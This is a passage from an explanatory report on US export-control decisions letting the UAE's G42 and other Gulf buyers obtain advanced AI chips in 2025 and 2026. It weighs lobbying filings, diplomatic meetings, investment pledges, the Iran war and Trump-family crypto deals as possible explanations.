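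On 19 November, the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. BIS was to monitor compliance. The approval was far smaller than the 100,000 chips a year that Reuters had reported for G42 in May. But under BIS's scoring, one GB300 counts as more than two H100s, so G42's allowance still exceeded the basic cap that the diffusion rule would have set for the whole UAE through 2027.

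On the same day, Commerce approved the same quantity, on the same terms, for Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. The Saudi crown prince had visited the White House the day before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the UAE embassy's lobbyists won G42's licence. The identical quantities suggest that officials had settled on a policy for both Gulf buyers, and the timing fits the Saudi visit better than anything in Akin's UAE log. That log has one entry for the three weeks before the approval, a text message on 7 November to an aide of Representative Jim Costa about "UAE-US Relations".

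Akin reported no contact with BIS, the licensing agency, on the UAE's behalf in 2025, though it did contact the agency for another client. In October and November it sent four text messages to Robert Burkett, the BIS chief of staff, on behalf of Costa Rica's trade promotion agency. Two were about arranging for the country's trade minister to meet Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and another Commerce under secretary. Akin sent the last of the four ten days before the G42 approval. Unless Akin left out contacts that the law required it to report, its lobbyists did not ask BIS to approve chips for G42.

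## 2026: licence-free exports and the dispute over what won them

On 10 July 2026 BIS let exporters ship advanced AI chips to G42 and Core42 without a licence. Its approval the previous November had capped G42 at the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips. The July rule has no cap, but the two companies lose their access on 6 April 2027 unless BIS renews it.

### What the July rule changed

BIS published the change in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). It moved the UAE from country groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile concerns) to A:5, one of the two trusted groups. The chip licence requirement had applied because of the D:4 listing, so the move alone would have exempted every buyer in the Emirates.

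BIS prevented that in two ways. For the most powerful chips, it relied on a remnant of the AI diffusion rule. The worldwide licence requirement from that rule is still in the regulations, although BIS enforces it only for some destinations, and BIS announced that it would keep enforcing it for the UAE. For a less powerful class of chips, it wrote the UAE into the licence requirement by name. It then exempted a list of approved buyers from both:

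| Buyer in the UAE | Advanced chips | Military and other sensitive goods | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence | No licence for many items | None |
| G42 and Core42 | No licence | Usual rules | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No licence | No licence for many items | None |
| MGX | Licence needed, with a favourable review promised | Usual rules | Not applicable |
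| Other companies | Licence needed | Usual rules | Not applicable |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. State-owned corporations do not count as government agencies, so Mubadala still needs licences. BIS kept its separate bans on certain uses and users, even for approved buyers. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) criticised press coverage that described the goods as simply licence-free.

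BIS expected the whole rule to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year and $950 in paperwork. G42 gained certainty, because it no longer had to wait for an exporter to apply for a licence and for several departments to agree.

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy can review ordinary applications, but BIS gave them no role in this process. The decision therefore rests with a few senior officials, whom a foreign minister or ambassador can reach more easily than a lobbyist can.

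BIS promised MGX, in a single sentence in the explanatory part of the rule, that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving the firm to export semiconductors and servers to the UAE. The promise gives MGX no legal right to a licence, but no other company got a similar promise.

### G42's talks about American owners

BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 would have to apply to stay on the list if they did not become "U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. BIS did not define the term, as Squire Patton Boggs noted. The term could refer to where a company is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or who owns it. Elsewhere in the chip rules, BIS goes by where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so selling shares to Americans might not be enough if G42 stayed in Abu Dhabi. Under a note to the list, the access also expires automatically unless BIS announces otherwise. Even with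 American owners, G42 would be wise to get an answer from BIS in writing.

G42 started looking at a sale within days. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that it was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to the UAE newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). In September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about raising billions of dollars from outside investors. Two days later, according to the business news site AGBI, Bloomberg reported that G42 was also considering selling a majority stake to American companies. As far as is publicly known, G42 had not agreed a sale by early December, four months before the deadline.

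A majority sale would mean Sheikh Tahnoon giving up control. That would ease the worry about a national security adviser policing his own company, but it would also be a remarkable concession for a chip supply. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* places the talks in a series of concessions. G42 removed its Huawei equipment, and in February 2026 it built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres, each time receiving a permission that would expire.

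### Akin's filing for the first half of 2026

The embassy paid Akin $2,973,777.09 in 26 payments between January and June 2026, according to the firm's *Supplemental Statement*. That is about $496,000 a month, less than the 2025 average of $541,000. Akin passed $330,000 to American Defense International and $212,500 to Bullpen Strategy Group. It also paid $514,276.50 to unnamed research consultants, more than in all of 2025.

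Akin logged 146 contacts for the embassy in those six months. None of the entries mentions AI, chips, G42, Core42 or MGX. On 2 March the firm sent 15 emails about the UAE's response to the Iran conflict, all to Republican offices. Twelve entries concern a bill called the UAE Accountability Act of 2026, all of them contacts with the same clerk at the House Financial Services Committee. Most of the others are requests for meetings, or follow-ups about "USA-UAE Relations".

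Some of those meetings could have covered chips. Akin asked for one with a lawyer on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export-control law, and emailed Senator Chuck Schumer's office about a meeting for Mubadala. Its general description of the work again includes advice on "export controls policy developments". Akin was more specific about its work for another client, Costa Rica, logging five contacts with the State Department about Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for AI and chips.

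Only one of Akin's UAE entries names an executive-branch official, and it is probably a mistake. On 8 May Akin emailed Michael DeSombre, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia, to arrange a meeting for a "representative of Prime Minister". DeSombre has no responsibility for the Gulf, and Akin listed the same official, date and purpose under Cambodia. Apart from that entry, Akin reported no contact with the executive branch for the UAE in the six months before the rule.

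The log ends on 30 June, ten days before BIS acted. Any contacts in early July should appear in the next statement, due at the end of January 2027. They would have come very late to affect a rule that rewrites several parts of the export regulations.

The case for Akin's influence behind the scenes is better, though nothing public ties its advice to the terms of the July rule. The embassy paid the firm about $9.5 million over the 18 months to June 2026, partly for legal and policy advice. An Akin lawyer could have drafted the argument that the ambassador then made to the Commerce Secretary. An embassy could plausibly want that kind of help from a law firm, and the filings would record it as a phrase in a list of services, with no entry in the contact log.

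### Sheikh Tahnoon and the ambassador

In many of the meetings Akin requested, someone else would do the talking. In one February email, Akin asked for a meeting between Ambassador Otaiba and Senator Dick Durbin. In another, it asked for a meeting between Sultan Al Jaber, a UAE minister, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Diplomats do not have to register as foreign agents, so the public can see the meeting request but not what the ambassador said.

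Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, did not need Akin to get meetings at the White House. He met Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, in June 2024, three months before Semafor reported the first licence for G42. He met President Trump on 18 March 2025, and the two governments announced their AI partnership less than two months later. Both times, a decision that helped G42 came fairly soon after he had spoken to people who could influence it, and no comparable sequence is known for Akin.

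This is only evidence of timing, since his government post would have brought him such meetings anyway. He also did not get everything he wanted. In October 2025, after BIS left G42 out of the first exports under the partnership, a spokesperson was still arguing that the company could safely house and own the most advanced chips, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

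### Money, American companies and the Iran war

A few days after Sheikh Tahnoon's visit in March 2025, the UAE promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The clearest sign that this affected chip exports came in October 2025, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was holding up Nvidia's sales to the UAE until the Emirates settled the promised investments. The hold cannot have been complete, because Microsoft had received licences in September. But if the report is right, the official in charge of licensing treated the investments as part of the deal.

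In July 2026, BIS again cited investment as one of its reasons. It valued the UAE's direct investment in the United States at "over $1 trillion". That figure is so close to the pledge that it probably includes money the Emirates have promised but not yet spent. Publicly visible spending is much smaller. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reported that MGX was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets and had just co-led a funding round for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *UAE’s AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026) reported that Core42 took 20 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Minneapolis. Otaiba was still promoting continued investment in October, according to *UAE is powering along with US technology co-operation, Yousef Al Otaiba says* (Combs, 2026).

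Some critics argue that the US government gave away too much. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, published on the legal website Just Security, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argued that it was unclear what the United States had got in return. Their objection would hold even if every official had acted honestly, because a government that grants access before the other side has delivered has less to bargain with later. The April deadline preserves some leverage over G42, but none over the UAE's government agencies.

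Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the rule "inaccurate". He argued that the rule would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The text of the rule partly supports him. BIS still requires licences for companies it has not approved, and it keeps an export control officer in the UAE. It also wrote that the country had become a regional leader in controlling trade in sensitive goods. But BIS had attached security and reporting conditions to G42's November approval, and it wrote none into the company's July entry. Whether the rule strengthens security now depends largely on the monitoring that G42 installed in February and on whatever the two governments have agreed in private.

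American companies also had reasons to want the rule. In September 2025 G42 was negotiating with Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Google to become tenants of its Abu Dhabi campus, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (2025), which cited Semafor. OpenAI and Oracle were already partners in Stargate UAE, the first cluster there. The eight companies that BIS approved in July were these seven and Apple, and they got broader access than G42 with no expiry date. The list looks as if officials drew it up with the campus's tenants in mind.

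What those companies wanted does not fully explain the treatment of G42, because BIS could have approved G42's tenants and still required G42 to apply for licences. But Nvidia gains from every additional buyer, and the Trump administration had a policy reason to include G42. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had argued since 2025 that Gulf countries would turn to Chinese suppliers if the United States refused to sell to them. In January 2026 he appeared at Davos with G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners* (PR Newswire, 2026), a press release on the event, shows how closely the company and the White House had aligned their public case.

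The Iran war explains the timing of the rule better than it explains why the rule included licence-free chips. BIS wrote that the UAE had "played a key role advancing U.S. interests" during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connected the rule with the UAE's growing importance to American strategy on Iran. Easier access to military equipment is a natural reward for a wartime partner. But the war came after the AI partnership of May 2025 and G42's approval that November, so it cannot have caused either. BIS linked the licence-free chips to the 2025 partnership.

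### The stablecoin and the World Liberty stake

The most serious allegation is that business deals with the president's family influenced the approvals. Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024. It issues USD1, a stablecoin (a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar). The issuer invests the dollars that buyers exchange for tokens, mainly in government debt, and earns the interest until someone cashes the tokens in.

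MGX used USD1, World Liberty's new coin, to pay for its $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. At an interest rate of 4%, the $2 billion in reserves backing those tokens would earn about $80 million a year for as long as Binance held them.

The Wall Street Journal reported a second deal in January 2026. A company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million, four days before Trump took office. The main dates are:

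| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty |
| 18 March 2025 | Sheikh Tahnoon meets Trump at the White House |
| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will pay Binance in USD1 |
| 15 May 2025 | The US and the UAE announce the AI partnership |
| 19 November 2025 | Commerce Department approves chips for G42 |
| 10 July 2026 | BIS removes the licence requirement for G42 and promises MGX a favourable review |

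The dispute is about the administration's motive. Before the July rule, Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, on which Elizabeth Warren is the senior Democrat, wrote that the administration had taken at least ten actions benefiting the UAE since the investment, including chip and arms deals. They concluded that the pattern raised "the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme. Warren called the World Liberty stake corruption and demanded that the administration reverse the chip sales. Senator Chris Murphy had cited the stablecoin deal in 2025 as a reason to block arms sales to the UAE. Akin's log records 14 contacts about his resolutions on 9 June that year, so these are its closest connection to the affair.

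The White House has replied that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that he has no conflict of interest. Trump said in February 2026 that he had not known about the 49% stake and that his sons handled the business. But a trust run by a president's children does not stop him from learning who has paid them or from benefiting from the money.

But the critics have not shown that anyone traded chips for crypto. A September 2025 New York Times investigation of the two deals found no evidence that one was explicitly offered in return for the other. The Biden administration had also let G42 buy Nvidia chips before World Liberty had a stablecoin to sell. And Humain, the Saudi company whose allowance matched G42's, had no known part in the World Liberty deals. The comparison with Humain is imperfect, because the Trump family's property business has Saudi partners too, but it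 suggests that the administration would have allowed chip sales to the Gulf in 2025 even without the stablecoin.

The promise to MGX is harder to explain, and BIS gave no reason for singling the firm out. The Iran war does not account for it, and MGX is an investment firm rather than one of the cloud companies that want to run data centres in Abu Dhabi. BIS may have wanted to help a fund that has put billions of dollars into American AI companies, or officials may have wanted to please a business partner of the president's family.
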